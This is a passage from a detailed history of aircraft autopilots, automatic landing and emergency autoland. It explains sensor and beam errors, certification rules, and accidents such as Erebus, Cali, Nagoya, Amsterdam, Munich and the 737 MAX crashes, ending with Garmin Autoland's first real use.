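Small changes outside the aircraft can also have large effects. For example, uneven ground before the runway can make the radio altimeter's readings misleading. The ground profiles EASA lists for testing include a sea wall, where the ground rises 20 feet at a point 200 feet before the runway.

If an aircraft crosses the wall with its wheels 40 feet above runway level, its altimeter reading drops from 60 feet to 40. A flare set to begin at 50 feet begins late, and the autopilot registers the drop as a rapid descent. Averaged over one second, the measured descent rate is 32 feet per second instead of 12. In BLEU's flare law, the sum that determines how hard the autopilot raises the nose changes from −5 feet to −95. Designers can smooth the signal or cap the command, but too much smoothing delays the response to a real descent.

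A slope can be just as misleading. In another profile, the ground rises at 12.5 per cent towards the runway. An aircraft crossing it at 70 metres per second is descending at 12 feet per second, but its altimeter shows a descent of about 41 feet per second.

Beam errors use up much of the permitted 27 feet of sideways error even when the transmitter meets its standard. The FAA's 1968 circular allowed 10 feet for a misaligned localizer, 5 microamps of needle current for bends in the beam, and another 5 for receiver error. On a typical localizer, 5 microamps is about 12 feet at the start of the runway. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of 10, 12 and 12 feet come to about 20 feet and leave only about 18 for the aircraft.

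Manufacturers could subtract excessive beam errors from their flight-test results. This was a fair way to judge the autopilot, but the results then applied only at airports that kept the beam within tolerance. The hangar at Doha bent the beam permanently, but an aircraft taxiing near the antenna or flying over it may disturb it for only a few seconds. In low visibility, controllers therefore keep aircraft and vehicles out of critical areas around the antennas. In good weather they often don't, so a crew practising an automatic landing may have a less accurate beam to follow than it would in fog.

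Designers also made autopilots less dependent on the beam. In the DC-9 system that Saul and Wilson described, the autopilot stored the aircraft's rate of descent as it passed a radio marker near the runway. It then held that rate while phasing out the glideslope signal, which was often distorted at low height. In *Inertially Augmented Automatic Landing System*, a study for the FAA, Bleeg, Tisdale and Vircks (1972) studied adding inertial measurements to an autopilot following an imperfect beam. Inertial sensors measure the aircraft's own motion, so an autopilot can use them to tell a real sideways movement from a sudden shift in the beam.

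### Approving the airline

A certificated aircraft can't carry passengers into fog until the regulator approves the airline. In Britain, the Air Registration Board certificated the VC10, but BOAC needed the Board of Trade's permission to use lower weather limits. The FAA wants the flight manual to include a warning that the demonstrated performance "does not constitute operational approval for Category III use".

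Under the FAA's 1999 criteria, an airline had to make at least 100 successful landings with the system in each type of aircraft. It could make them on passenger flights, and up to half could be on runways without Category II or III procedures. Crews had to record every attempt, including approaches they abandoned. If too many attempts failed, the airline might need to make more landings, change its procedures, accept lower wind limits or modify the equipment. The FAA could accept fewer landings from an airline with a small fleet.

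European practice defines success in similar detail. *Operational demonstration form Auto Approach and Auto Land Performance* (2016), from Kosovo's civil aviation authority (AACK), counts an automatic landing as successful only if the aircraft touches down between 60 and 900 metres past the start of the runway. The system must also complete the flare without a relevant failure, and the aircraft must not descend too fast or bank too steeply.

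An airline's demonstration landings test things the manufacturer's simulation leaves out, such as whether the airline's crews follow the procedures and whether the airports on its routes have good enough beams.

Approval also came in steps. An airline might start with a minimum runway visual range of 300 metres and, after a successful demonstration, go down to 175 metres, or to 75 with a fail-operational system. The FAA approved particular runways for particular aircraft, and runways with irregular ground in front of them could need a special evaluation. Pilots, dispatchers and mechanics needed training.

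For the first year, the airline sent the FAA a monthly summary of satisfactory and unsatisfactory approaches, with the reasons for any failures. To keep its Category III status, each aircraft typically had to use the system successfully, or pass a check on the ground, at least once every 30 days.

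## 1965 to 2014: Navigation, speed and energy pass to the computers

While airlines were learning to land automatically, autopilots were taking over more of the flight between take-off and landing. In 1945, an autopilot held the attitude and heading the pilot set. Over the next 40 years, engineers added outer loops for height, speed and finally the whole route, so pilots spent less time steering and more time choosing targets for the autopilot.

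### Holding height and speed

Altitude hold stops rising or sinking air from changing the aircraft's height. Its outer loop compares the measured height with a target:

target climb angle = gain × height error

With a gain of 1 degree per 100 feet, an aircraft that is 200 feet low climbs at 2 degrees, and the climb becomes shallower as it nears the target. The inner loop moves the elevator to reach each angle.

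An aircraft slows down as it climbs unless its engines produce more thrust. In a long climb at 2 degrees with unchanged thrust, it loses about 10 metres per second every half minute. An autothrottle prevents this by measuring airspeed and moving the throttles to correct any error. BLEU had used one for its automatic landings.

The Boeing engineer Lambregts (1983) wrote in *Functional Integration of Vertical Flight Path and Speed Control Using Energy Principles* that engineers usually designed the autopilot first and added the autothrottle to complement it. The autopilot controlled height with the elevator and the autothrottle controlled speed with the engines, but neither adjusted for what the other was doing.

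### Why the two loops fight

An aircraft's energy is the sum of the energy it has from its height and the energy it has from its speed:

*E* = *mgh* + *mv*² ÷ 2

where *m* is mass, *h* is height and *v* is speed. Engines add energy and drag removes it. The elevator mostly converts one kind into the other, since raising the nose turns speed into height.

Suppose an aircraft on approach should be flying at 70 metres per second, but it is 5 metres per second too fast and 37 metres too low. The extra speed is worth almost exactly 37 metres of height, so its total energy is right. It only needs to raise its nose, and the throttles can stay where they are.

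Separate loops handle this badly. The autothrottle reduces thrust because the speed is high, while the autopilot raises the nose because the height is low. Both actions slow the aircraft, so it reaches the right height flying too slowly, and the autothrottle has to add the thrust back. Lambregts called this a "no-win situation" for the autothrottle, because it could either control speed poorly or move the throttles so much that pilots objected.

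A bigger problem arises when the engines reach full thrust. For small climb angles, measured in radians,

climb angle + acceleration ÷ *g* = (thrust − drag) ÷ weight

If thrust exceeds drag by 10 per cent of the aircraft's weight, the aircraft can climb at about 6 degrees without losing speed, or accelerate at a tenth of a *g* in level flight. If the autopilot holds a 9-degree climb instead, the aircraft loses about 1 knot every second. An aircraft flying 40 knots above its stalling speed would stall in about 40 seconds, even with both loops working as designed. Lambregts wrote that in numerous incidents, large autopilot commands had used up the available thrust and led to a stall or excessive speed.

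### Total energy control

NASA paid Boeing to develop a combined system between 1979 and 1981. In this design, called the total energy control system, the throttles control the total energy and the elevator divides it between height and speed. Each error below is the target minus the actual value, and the system adds the errors up over time:

thrust change ∝ climb-angle error + acceleration error ÷ *g*

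nose-down elevator change ∝ acceleration error ÷ *g* − climb-angle error

If the system tries to remove a tenth of each error every second, the aircraft that is too fast and too low needs a climb angle of about 0.05 radians and an acceleration of about −0.05 *g*. Their sum is about zero, so the throttles barely move. The acceleration minus the climb angle is about −0.1, so the system raises the nose.

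The system also has rules for when thrust reaches its limit. In an ordinary climb, it maintains speed and lets the aircraft climb more slowly than the pilot asked. On a glideslope, it keeps to the path and lets the speed change. If the aircraft slows to about 1.3 times its stalling speed in either case, the system gives priority to preventing it from slowing further.

NASA and Boeing tested the system on a modified 737 in September 1985, making five flights over three weeks. *NASA B737 Flight Test Results of the Total Energy Control System* (Bruce, 1987) reports the results. In one test, the aircraft descended 600 feet and gained 20 knots while the throttles moved only half a degree. In another, it divided its spare energy equally between climbing and accelerating, climbing at about 35 feet per second until it reached the chosen speed, then at up to 70.

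At high altitude, the aircraft's real throttle limits were lower than the limits in the software, so the system didn't switch to its rules for limited thrust. Height errors reached 100 to 150 feet, compared with less than 20 feet in speed changes at medium altitude. The high-altitude manoeuvre had worked on NASA's simulator. Bruce concluded that no gain needed adjusting in flight, but reported that doubling one gain cut the largest speed error in a long climb from 5 knots to about 3.

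Pilots had long complained that older autothrottles moved too much, and they liked the new system. This is encouraging, although there were only five flights and Boeing was reporting on its own design. Decades later, in *An Assessment of Aircraft Control via SISO Control Loops*, Spark, González and colleagues still described the combined system as an alternative to the older arrangement.

### Inertial navigation and the flight management computer

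To follow a route, an autopilot also needs to know where the aircraft is. Radio beacons can provide its position over land, but their signals don't cover the oceans. An inertial navigation system measures acceleration and uses gyroscopes to keep track of direction. It adds up the acceleration over time to find the speed, then adds up the speed to find the position. Small errors add up too, so a system that drifts by 1 nautical mile an hour is 5 nautical miles off after a five-hour crossing.

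Crews entered the waypoints along a route, and the inertial system calculated the heading, distance and arrival time for each. During the fuel crisis of the 1970s, manufacturers also introduced computers that worked out economical ways to fly. Pilots still had to combine the information from these systems themselves and could make mistakes doing so, according to a Boeing history reproduced in *Boeing's Flight Deck* (Mahr, 2009).

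Boeing began developing the 767 in the late 1970s and combined its navigation and performance calculations in a single flight management computer. A database of about 100 kilobytes held airports, beacons, airways and approach procedures. The computer used signals from ground beacons to correct the drift in inertial navigation, and predicted time and fuel from the wind and the aircraft's weight, speed and height. At first it could guide the aircraft only along the horizontal route. Vertical guidance took considerably more work, presumably because a good climb or descent depends on weight, wind and thrust as well as position.

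Boeing had another reason to automate this work. In July 1981 an industry task force decided that two pilots were no less safe than a crew of three, so Boeing designed the 767's cockpit for two pilots, with no flight engineer. *757/767 Flight Management System* (Peal, 1980) describes a system that handled economical flight profiles and landing in all weathers. Aviation Week (1982) reported that people expected the new digital equipment to affect airlines as much as radio navigation and two-way voice radio had half a century earlier.

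### From a stored route to an aileron

The flight management computer is at the top of the nested loops described in the first section. The table shows how one correction passes down through them when an aircraft is 500 metres left of its route. It uses the first section's gains and assumes that the computer commands 1 degree of heading change for every 50 metres of error.

| Part of the system | What it decides | Result in this example |
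|---|---|---|
| Crew and database | Which waypoint comes next | A route leading due north |
| Flight management computer | The heading needed to return to the route | 10 degrees east of north |
| Heading loop | The bank needed to reach that heading | 10 degrees to the right |
| Inner loop | The aileron movement needed to reach that bank | 5 degrees at first |
| Servo | How to move the aileron | The aileron moves and the aircraft rolls |

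A crew can take over at several levels by changing the next waypoint, choosing a heading themselves, or disconnecting the autopilot and flying by hand. In practice, the computers' roles often overlapped. Lambregts complained that in the latest airliners of the time, three computer systems could each control the flight path and speed. He wanted the navigation computer only to send targets and the flight control computer to do all the control.

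This arrangement gave the autopilot more authority without giving it a stronger servo. The same 5 degrees of aileron could now help steer an aircraft across an ocean. But one wrong entry at the top could also send the aircraft somewhere dangerous, even if every loop below worked perfectly.

### When the goal is wrong

On 28 November 1979, an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people aboard. Fourteen months earlier, a typing error had moved the route's destination point about 27 nautical miles to the west, according to NZHistory's *Erebus flight path map*. The mistaken route ran over flat sea ice, as did the route shown in the crew's briefing. The airline then changed the coordinates so that the route crossed the mountain, but didn't tell the crew. According to NZHistory's *Erebus disaster*, they entered the new coordinates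 on the morning of the flight.

The coordinates therefore matched the airline's intended route but not the route the crew thought they were flying. The accident report blamed the pilots for flying too low in white-out, when snow and cloud blend together, while a royal commission blamed the unannounced change, according to Te Ara's *The Erebus disaster*. A court later ruled that the commission's judge had exceeded his terms of reference. A more reliable autopilot would not have helped under either explanation.

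On 20 December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, wanted to fly directly to Rozo, a beacon near the runway. Their chart identified it as "R", so they entered "R" in the flight management computer, but in the computer's database "R" meant Romeo, a beacon at least 130 nautical miles away. According to the official findings, published by the FAA, one pilot selected Romeo without checking the entry or getting the other pilot's approval, both of which the airline's procedures required.

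The aircraft began a smooth left turn towards Romeo. The crew noticed something was wrong, but 87 seconds passed before they switched to a heading of their own and turned right, according to Aviation Safety Network. By then they were descending among mountains. When the ground proximity warning sounded, they added power and raised the nose, but the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that add drag, were still out. The 757 hit a mountain at about 8,900 feet. The crash killed 159 people, according to Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Boeing 757-223 near Buga*.

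The protections in earlier sections don't address this kind of error. If three channels have the same wrong waypoint, they all agree, so voting doesn't detect the error. A turn within the bank angle limit can still take the aircraft towards a mountain. The hardover tests gave a pilot three seconds to respond after recognising a fault, but a crew with a wrong waypoint may first have to work out whether anything is wrong. Switching off the automatic turn doesn't return the aircraft to where it was.

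A wrong mode can do similar harm. Suppose a pilot enters "33" on a panel that can control either the angle or the rate of descent. The autopilot accurately follows whichever the panel is set to. In angle mode, "33" means 3.3 degrees, which at 70 metres per second is about 800 feet a minute. In rate mode, it means 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast.

Designers can block some bad targets by having the software compare them with known limits. During the 1985 tests, a pilot asked for more speed than the 737's flaps could safely withstand. The system held about 166 knots, 20 below the requested speed, until the pilot lowered the target. Checking that the entry existed could not have revealed the Cali crew's mistake, because Rozo and Romeo were both real beacons. A distance check might have caught it, because the aircraft was only 63 nautical miles from the Cali beacon when the crew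 first contacted the approach controller, and a waypoint more than twice as far away was suspicious.

Later flight management computers check the accuracy of their position estimates. They calculate a circle that should contain the aircraft 95 per cent of the time, and alert the crew if the circle becomes too large for the procedure. Alaska Airlines used this capability in 1995 to fly an approach between the mountains at Juneau. It helps an aircraft follow a narrow route accurately, even if the crew have selected the wrong one.

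### The height rules catch up

American rules on how low a crew could use the autopilot changed much more slowly than the equipment. From 1965, crews at an airline with an approved system could leave the autopilot engaged until touchdown, but until 1997 they had to climb to at least 500 feet after take-off before engaging it.

The FAA's *Revision to Minimum Altitudes for the Use of an Autopilot* (1997) let the agency authorise individual airlines to engage the autopilot at lower altitudes, provided the aircraft's flight manual gave a minimum height for doing so. The FAA argued that pilots who weren't busy with the controls could watch for other aircraft and notice malfunctions sooner. The argument was plausible, but the FAA gave no accident figures to support it. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority welcomed the end of "arbitrary takeoff limitations" but objected that the change came without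 detailed requirements for the equipment.

The FAA later called this a stopgap because it did not change the approach rules. In its 2012 proposal, it described pilots who had to disconnect the autopilot halfway through a descending final turn and fly the rest by hand, although existing autopilots could have stayed engaged.

A new rule took effect on 4 April 2014. It tied the minimum use height more closely to what each aircraft's manufacturer had demonstrated:

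| Phase of flight | Minimum use height from 2014 |
|---|---|
| Take-off | The engagement height in the flight manual, or the old minimum if the manual gives none |
| En route | Unchanged: the higher of 500 feet or twice the altitude loss |
| Approach, if a malfunction causes little or no altitude loss | 50 feet |
| Landing with an approved automatic system | None |

On a satellite-guided approach with a decision height of 250 feet, for example, the old rule required the crew to disconnect such an autopilot at 200 feet. Under the new rule it could stay engaged down to 50 feet, which adds 12 or 13 seconds of automatic flight when descending at 12 feet per second. The new rule also allowed automatic landing systems that didn't depend on radio beams from the ground.

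According to the FAA, regulators had revised the technical standards for autopilots eight times since 1959, most recently in 2006, but hadn't significantly amended the operating rules since 31 December 1964. That is a gap of 49 years, if the 1965 permission for automatic touchdowns isn't counted. Airlines with older autopilots could keep using the old minimum heights, and the FAA could still require a greater height than the manual's because of terrain or another safety concern.

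## 1994 to 2020: Accidents that tested the limits on automatic authority

At Erebus and Cali, the aircraft accurately followed the wrong route. In the four cases in the table, the crew had chosen the right runway or route, but an automatic system endangered the aircraft by moving a control. Each time, a limit on the system's authority failed to protect the crew.

| Case | What the automatic system moved | The limit that failed |
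|---|---|---|
| Nagoya, 1994 | The horizontal stabilizer | The pilot's ability to overpower the autopilot |
| Amsterdam, 2009 | The throttles | The phase of flight in which the system could close them |
| Munich, 2011 | The ailerons, rudder and nosewheel | The conditions in which the autopilot could safely land |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | The horizontal stabilizer | How far the system could move it |

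### Nagoya: two controls for the same axis

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which added thrust and set the automatic system to climb away. He pushed the control column forward to keep descending. The crew then engaged the autopilots, possibly hoping they would return the aircraft to the glideslope, but the autopilots commanded a climb.

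The A300 controls pitch with its elevators and its horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, which tilts as a whole to trim the aircraft. By pushing the column, the first officer overpowered the autopilot's hold on the elevators, as the designers intended. But according to Japan's official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, 1996), the autopilot still controlled the stabilizer. It responded to his push as it would to a load that needed trimming out, by tilting the stabilizer nose-up. The NTSB (1994) calculated from the flight recorder that the stabilizer moved from 5.3 degrees nose-up to its limit of 12.8 degrees in 18 seconds.

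For a while the two surfaces roughly cancelled each other out and the aircraft kept descending. Then a system meant to prevent a stall added thrust, and the captain later added more to go around. The engines hang below the wings, so extra thrust raises the nose. Even with the elevators fully down, the nose rose to 52 degrees and the speed fell to 78 knots. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard.

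In most modes, the autopilot disconnected if a pilot pushed or pulled with more than 15 kilograms of force (33 pounds), a safeguard similar to one on the Trident's test aircraft in the 1960s. But this disconnect didn't work in go-around mode, or close to the ground in landing mode, and neither did the trim switches on the control wheels. The NTSB found that Boeing and Douglas autopilots had several ways to disconnect, or to stop the trim, when a pilot resisted, and that these worked at any height.

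The crew also had no sound to warn them that the stabilizer was moving. Airbus had designed a warning called a "whooler" that sounded whenever the stabilizer moved. British regulators complained that it sounded too much during automatic landings and asked Airbus to reduce this, but Airbus removed the warning from automatic flight altogether.

### A known fault and an optional repair

Pilots and autopilots had worked against each other in this way in three earlier incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993, Airbus offered a software change that made the autopilot disconnect under the same 15-kilogram force in go-around mode above 400 feet. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the change would have prevented the dangerous stabilizer position at Nagoya.

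Airbus labelled the change "Recommended" rather than "Mandatory", so China Airlines planned to make it whenever a flight control computer needed repair. The airline had six aircraft with two computers each, and had sent four computers for repair in 1991 and eight in 1992. At those rates, modifying all 12 would have taken between 18 months and three years. In the ten months before the crash, none needed repair.

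After the crash, Taiwan's authorities ordered the airline to make the change promptly, and it finished within about four months. France required the change within 24 months, and the FAA gave American operators 60 days. The NTSB objected that even with the change, the autopilot would not disconnect below 400 feet when a pilot applied force to the controls. Airbus replied that pilots would need only slight inputs at that height and that the forces shouldn't become very high before landing. But an aircraft descending at 12 feet per second takes 33 seconds to reach the ground from 400 feet, which is longer than the 18 seconds the stabilizer at Nagoya took to reach its limit.

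### The override rule of 2006

The Nagoya crash was the main reason for an FAA study of how crews and automation worked together, which led to a new rule for autopilots. Designers had assumed that pilots would disconnect the autopilot before moving the controls themselves, but the FAA decided that this was no longer a safe assumption. The new rule took effect in May 2006. Under its current text, eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, an autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when a pilot overrides it, and neither may an autothrottle when a pilot moves the thrust levers.

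The earlier overpower tests checked whether a pilot was strong enough to resist the autopilot. The new rule also covers what the autopilot does while the pilot resists and what happens when the pilot lets go. If an autopilot trims against the pilot, disconnecting it can suddenly pitch the aircraft up or down.

The FAA thought it unwise to ban overriding the autopilot, since a pilot might need to do it to avoid a collision or when the disconnect button had failed. One member of the group that helped write the rule objected to calling an override "normal" because people might treat it as the usual way to disconnect. The agency kept the classification because calling an override abnormal would have allowed larger disturbances, possibly large enough to injure people, but it clarified that an override was not the preferred way to disconnect.

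The rule also required protection against unsafe speeds. But according to the FAA, it applied only to new designs and some modified ones, which meant many airliners already in service could keep their older systems.

### Amsterdam: a landing that began at 1,950 feet

One of those airliners was the Boeing 737-800. Its autothrottle closed the throttles in the flare, once a radio altimeter showed that the aircraft was low enough. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines 737-800 was at about 1,950 feet on its approach to Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter gave a false reading (Reuters, *Altimeter triggered Turkish crash, says Dutch safety board*, 2009). The altimeter showed −8 feet, according to the Dutch Safety Board (2010), and the autothrottle reduced thrust as if the aircraft were about to land.

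The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked, so it kept following the glideslope. *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) describes this as a divergence between the autopilot and the autothrottle. It was a severe case of the conflict between separate control loops that Lambregts had described in 1983. If drag exceeds thrust by a tenth of the aircraft's weight, an aircraft on a 3-degree slope loses almost 1 knot every second, and the autopilot has to keep raising the nose to maintain lift. At first the closed throttles looked normal, because the aircraft was joining the glideslope from above and had to slow down.

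When the stall warning came, the first officer pushed the throttles forward. The captain then took control, but the autothrottle was still engaged and closed the throttles again. The crew applied full thrust too late to recover. The crash killed nine people, including all three pilots.

The Dutch Safety Board's final report, as summarised by Lacagnina (2010), attributed the accident to a "convergence of circumstances", including air traffic control and the crew's failure to notice the falling speed. But the autothrottle's design made the crew's task much harder, because it didn't compare the faulty altimeter with the second, working one. The Trident's earlier autothrottle had compared signals from two airspeed systems.

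A week after the crash, the Dutch Safety Board (2009) warned Boeing. Boeing had already told airlines not to use the affected autopilot or autothrottle for landing if an altimeter was known to be faulty before departure, but that didn't help a crew whose altimeter failed in flight. The FAA later ordered airlines to replace the autothrottle computers on affected 737s so that one wrong altimeter reading could no longer close the throttles early.

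### Munich: an automatic landing on an unprotected beam

On 3 November 2011, a Boeing 777 ran off the runway at Munich. The aircraft was equipped for Category IIIb landings and had no faults. As it was about to land automatically, a smaller jet that had just taken off flew in front of the localizer antenna and disturbed the beam. *Investigation Report*, from Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, found that all three of the 777's receivers picked up the same distorted signal, so comparing them wouldn't have helped and the aircraft detected no fault. The disturbance was also too brief for the ground monitors to register.

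The 777 rolled slightly left and touched down on its left wheels. The captain appears to have pressed the go-around button at that moment, but Boeing had designed the automatic go-around to switch off once a main wheel touched the ground. The autopilot then steered left, following the beam. The captain began pushing the right rudder pedal two seconds after touchdown, but this had no effect while the autopilot was engaged. The aircraft left the runway five seconds later.

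The autopilot disconnected only after both pilots had pushed hard on the pedals. With full right rudder and nothing opposing it, the aircraft turned sharply right, crossed the runway and stopped in the grass on the far side. Nobody was hurt.

The weather was good enough that controllers had stopped protecting the beam as they would for a Category II or III landing. They protected it when visibility fell to 600 metres or the cloud base fell below 200 feet. But the airline's manual recommended automatic landings when visibility was 2 kilometres or less or the cloud base was 500 feet or lower. In weather between those limits, the manual encouraged crews to land automatically even though controllers were not providing the protection that automatic landing had been designed around.

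The manual did tell pilots to guard the controls and be ready to take over. That had worked at Manchester in 2004, when a departing aircraft disturbed the beam and a 757 rolled unexpectedly during the flare. Its commander disconnected the autopilots and landed safely, according to the British accident report, *Boeing 757-3CQ, G-JMAA, 23 November 2004*. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, reports that a 787 crew at Sydney in 2015 also disconnected the autopilot at once when the localizer signal was disturbed at about 100 feet.

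After Munich, the airline improved its simulator training for beam disturbances below 50 feet and for go-arounds after touchdown. The crew had not told the controller that they planned an automatic landing, and the BFU thought that telling the controller should become standard worldwide. But this isn't enough if the crew and the controller expect different things. In September 2025, the crew of a 767 freighter told controllers at Sydney that they were practising an automatic landing and assumed the controllers would therefore protect the beam. The controllers didn't, because the weather was too good to require it. Two taxiing A380s disturbed the glideslope, and the 767 descended about 1,000 feet below it before the crew levelled off, according to ATSB's *767 freighter descended below glideslope after signal interference from taxiing aircraft* (2026). Boeing plans a software update for the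 767 in 2027.

### MCAS: from 0.6 degrees to 2.5

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) operated only while the pilots flew the 737 MAX by hand, so the 2006 override rule for autopilots didn't cover it. The FAA had considered extending the rule to other automatic controls, such as yaw dampers, but decided that this would exceed the project's scope and delay the rule.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engines produced extra lift that tended to raise the nose, so the pilot didn't have to pull back on the control column as hard as certification rules required. MCAS corrected this by tilting the stabilizer to push the nose down.

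In Boeing's original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when both the angle of attack and the load in *g* were high, and it could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds. The company removed the *g* condition because the aircraft could approach a stall at an ordinary 1 *g* at those speeds. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because each degree of stabilizer movement has less effect at low speed. Indonesian accident investigators and a US House of Representatives committee later confirmed both limits.

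But a single angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger MCAS, which could move the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated, with no limit on the total. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation took about 9 seconds. If the pilot used the electric trim switches, MCAS stopped, but it could start again five seconds later. A pilot who undid only 1.5 degrees of each full activation would be 4 degrees out of trim after four cycles.

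Earlier 737s also had switches that stopped the electric trim when the pilot moved the column against it. After Nagoya, the NTSB had contrasted this protection, among others, with the A300's design. MCAS bypassed the switches when the pilot pulled back, because it was meant to work while the pilot was pulling.

### Why the safety assessment fell behind

Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a category for failures that crews can manage. Such a failure was allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. In a fleet of 400 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year, that rate would mean 12 failures a year, and the pilots would have to recover from every one. A failure classed as "catastrophic" would have had to be about 10,000 times rarer, and no single fault could be allowed to cause it.

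The classification depended on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it within seconds. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, but had not simulated the other effects of a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, such as a false stall warning and disagreeing airspeed readings. The American hardover tests of the 1950s were stricter in this respect, because they had to reproduce a failure's effects on every axis.

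When Boeing increased MCAS's authority, its engineers concluded that the change wouldn't make a failure more serious, so they didn't fully reassess the system. The safety assessment Boeing submitted to the FAA still described the 0.6-degree limit, and some officials responsible for certification and training didn't know how much MCAS had changed. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

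### Two crashes and the redesign

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On the same aircraft's previous flight, another crew had stopped MCAS by switching off the electric trim, then landed safely.

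Boeing and the FAA responded by reminding pilots to use that procedure. Boeing began work on a software change, but the aircraft kept flying. In December, an FAA risk analysis estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. The crew switched off the electric trim, but at high speed the air loads made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. They switched the electric trim back on and MCAS activated again. The crash killed all 157 people aboard. China and other countries grounded the MAX within days, and the United States followed on 13 March.

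Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two angle-of-attack sensors and switches off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It can activate only once for each genuine increase in angle of attack, and cannot move the stabilizer further than the pilot can counter with the column. These changes make MCAS fail-passive when a single sensor is wrong, a standard British engineers had applied to autopilots in the 1960s. MCAS doesn't need to be fail-operational as long as pilots can fly the MAX safely without it, and the FAA concluded that they could.

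The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020, with simulator training for its pilots. The following month, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, and about significant changes to it during certification.

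## 2018 to 2026: Emergency autoland and machine learning in aircraft certification

In May 2020, while the 737 MAX was still grounded, the FAA certified Garmin's Autoland, a system with far more authority than MCAS. If the pilot of a small aircraft collapses, Autoland can take over, choose an airport, fly there, land, brake to a stop and shut down the engine. A passenger can start it by pressing one button.

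An accident in October 1999 inspired Garmin's emergency autoland system, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. A Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure, and its pilots stopped answering controllers almost four hours before it crashed, killing all six people aboard.

### What Autoland decides

Autoland can also start by itself, for example if the pilot stops responding to prompts. It then chooses a runway based on factors that include the runway's length, width and surface, the crosswind, terrain, weather and remaining fuel, according to AOPA's *Hands off*. The runway must also have a satellite-guided approach that covers both direction and height (Garmin, 2020). Autoland therefore doesn't need an ILS beam, which a hangar or a taxiing aircraft could bend. If the weather changes on the way, it can pick another airport.

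According to *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021), an article for EASA, Autoland first transmits a mayday message. Twenty-five seconds after activation, it announces the aircraft's registration, position, destination, runway and time to landing. It waits for a gap in the radio traffic before speaking. However, it can't act on a controller's instructions, so controllers have to move other aircraft out of its way.

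If the aircraft arrives too high or too fast, Autoland flies a holding pattern until it has descended and slowed down. It then lowers the landing gear and flaps, lines the nose up with the runway, and flares using a radio altimeter, much as BLEU's system did.

Garmin first practised the flare at altitude, on imaginary runways, where a mistake did no harm. It initially tried to land using satellite positions alone, but the results varied with signal quality, so it added the radio altimeter. Twin & Turbine's *Garmin Autoland* dates the first landing on a real runway to February 2016. AOPA dates the first automatic landing to 2014, perhaps because it counts landings on imaginary runways. It puts the total before certification at about 800. Even if all 800 went well, they show only that Autoland fails in fewer than about 1 landing in 270.

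### Why a less reliable system can be justified

Airliners that land automatically in Category III conditions need two or three copies of the important equipment. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that meeting the airliner standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would have put Autoland out of reach of most small aircraft. The FAA and EASA broadly agreed to relax some requirements because Autoland was only for emergencies:

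risk per flight = chance that the pilot is incapacitated × chance that Autoland then fails

Suppose that a lone pilot becomes incapacitated on 1 flight in a million, and that everyone aboard would then die without Autoland. If Autoland fails 1 time in 100, it reduces the risk of these deaths to 1 flight in 100 million. The same system would be unacceptable for routine use, because 1 landing in 100 would go wrong.

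This argument depends on passengers having no safer alternative, as when their only pilot is unconscious. Airlines couldn't use it for landing in fog, because their flights could divert to another airport.

The argument doesn't cover a system that takes over when nothing is wrong. If Autoland started unnecessarily on 1 flight in 10,000 and the pilot always let it land, its 1-in-100 failure rate would add a risk of 1 in a million per flight and eliminate the benefit. It is therefore important that a pilot can cancel Autoland by pressing the autopilot key or the disconnect button once.

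Straub wouldn't tell The Air Current which requirements the regulators had relaxed, so outsiders can't check how much redundancy the system has.

### The first emergency landing

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. It had two pilots and no passengers aboard. Autoland started automatically, flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it safely. This was the system's first use outside tests and demonstrations.

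Neither pilot was incapacitated, although Autoland's radio messages announced "pilot incapacitation". The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that both pilots put on oxygen masks immediately and chose to leave the system engaged, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). The company attributed that choice to the cloud, mountains and icing, the unexplained loss of pressure, and the "all-or-nothing" design of Garmin's emergency systems. The pilots monitored the landing and were ready to take over. In a statement reproduced in AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*, the FAA said only that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that the agency was investigating.

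The safety case had assumed a fully incapacitated crew. The flight manual supplement limits Autoland to emergencies "resulting from pilot incapacitation", although the FAA says partially incapacitated pilots may use it. Buffalo River Aviation relied on the captain's legal authority to break rules in an emergency.

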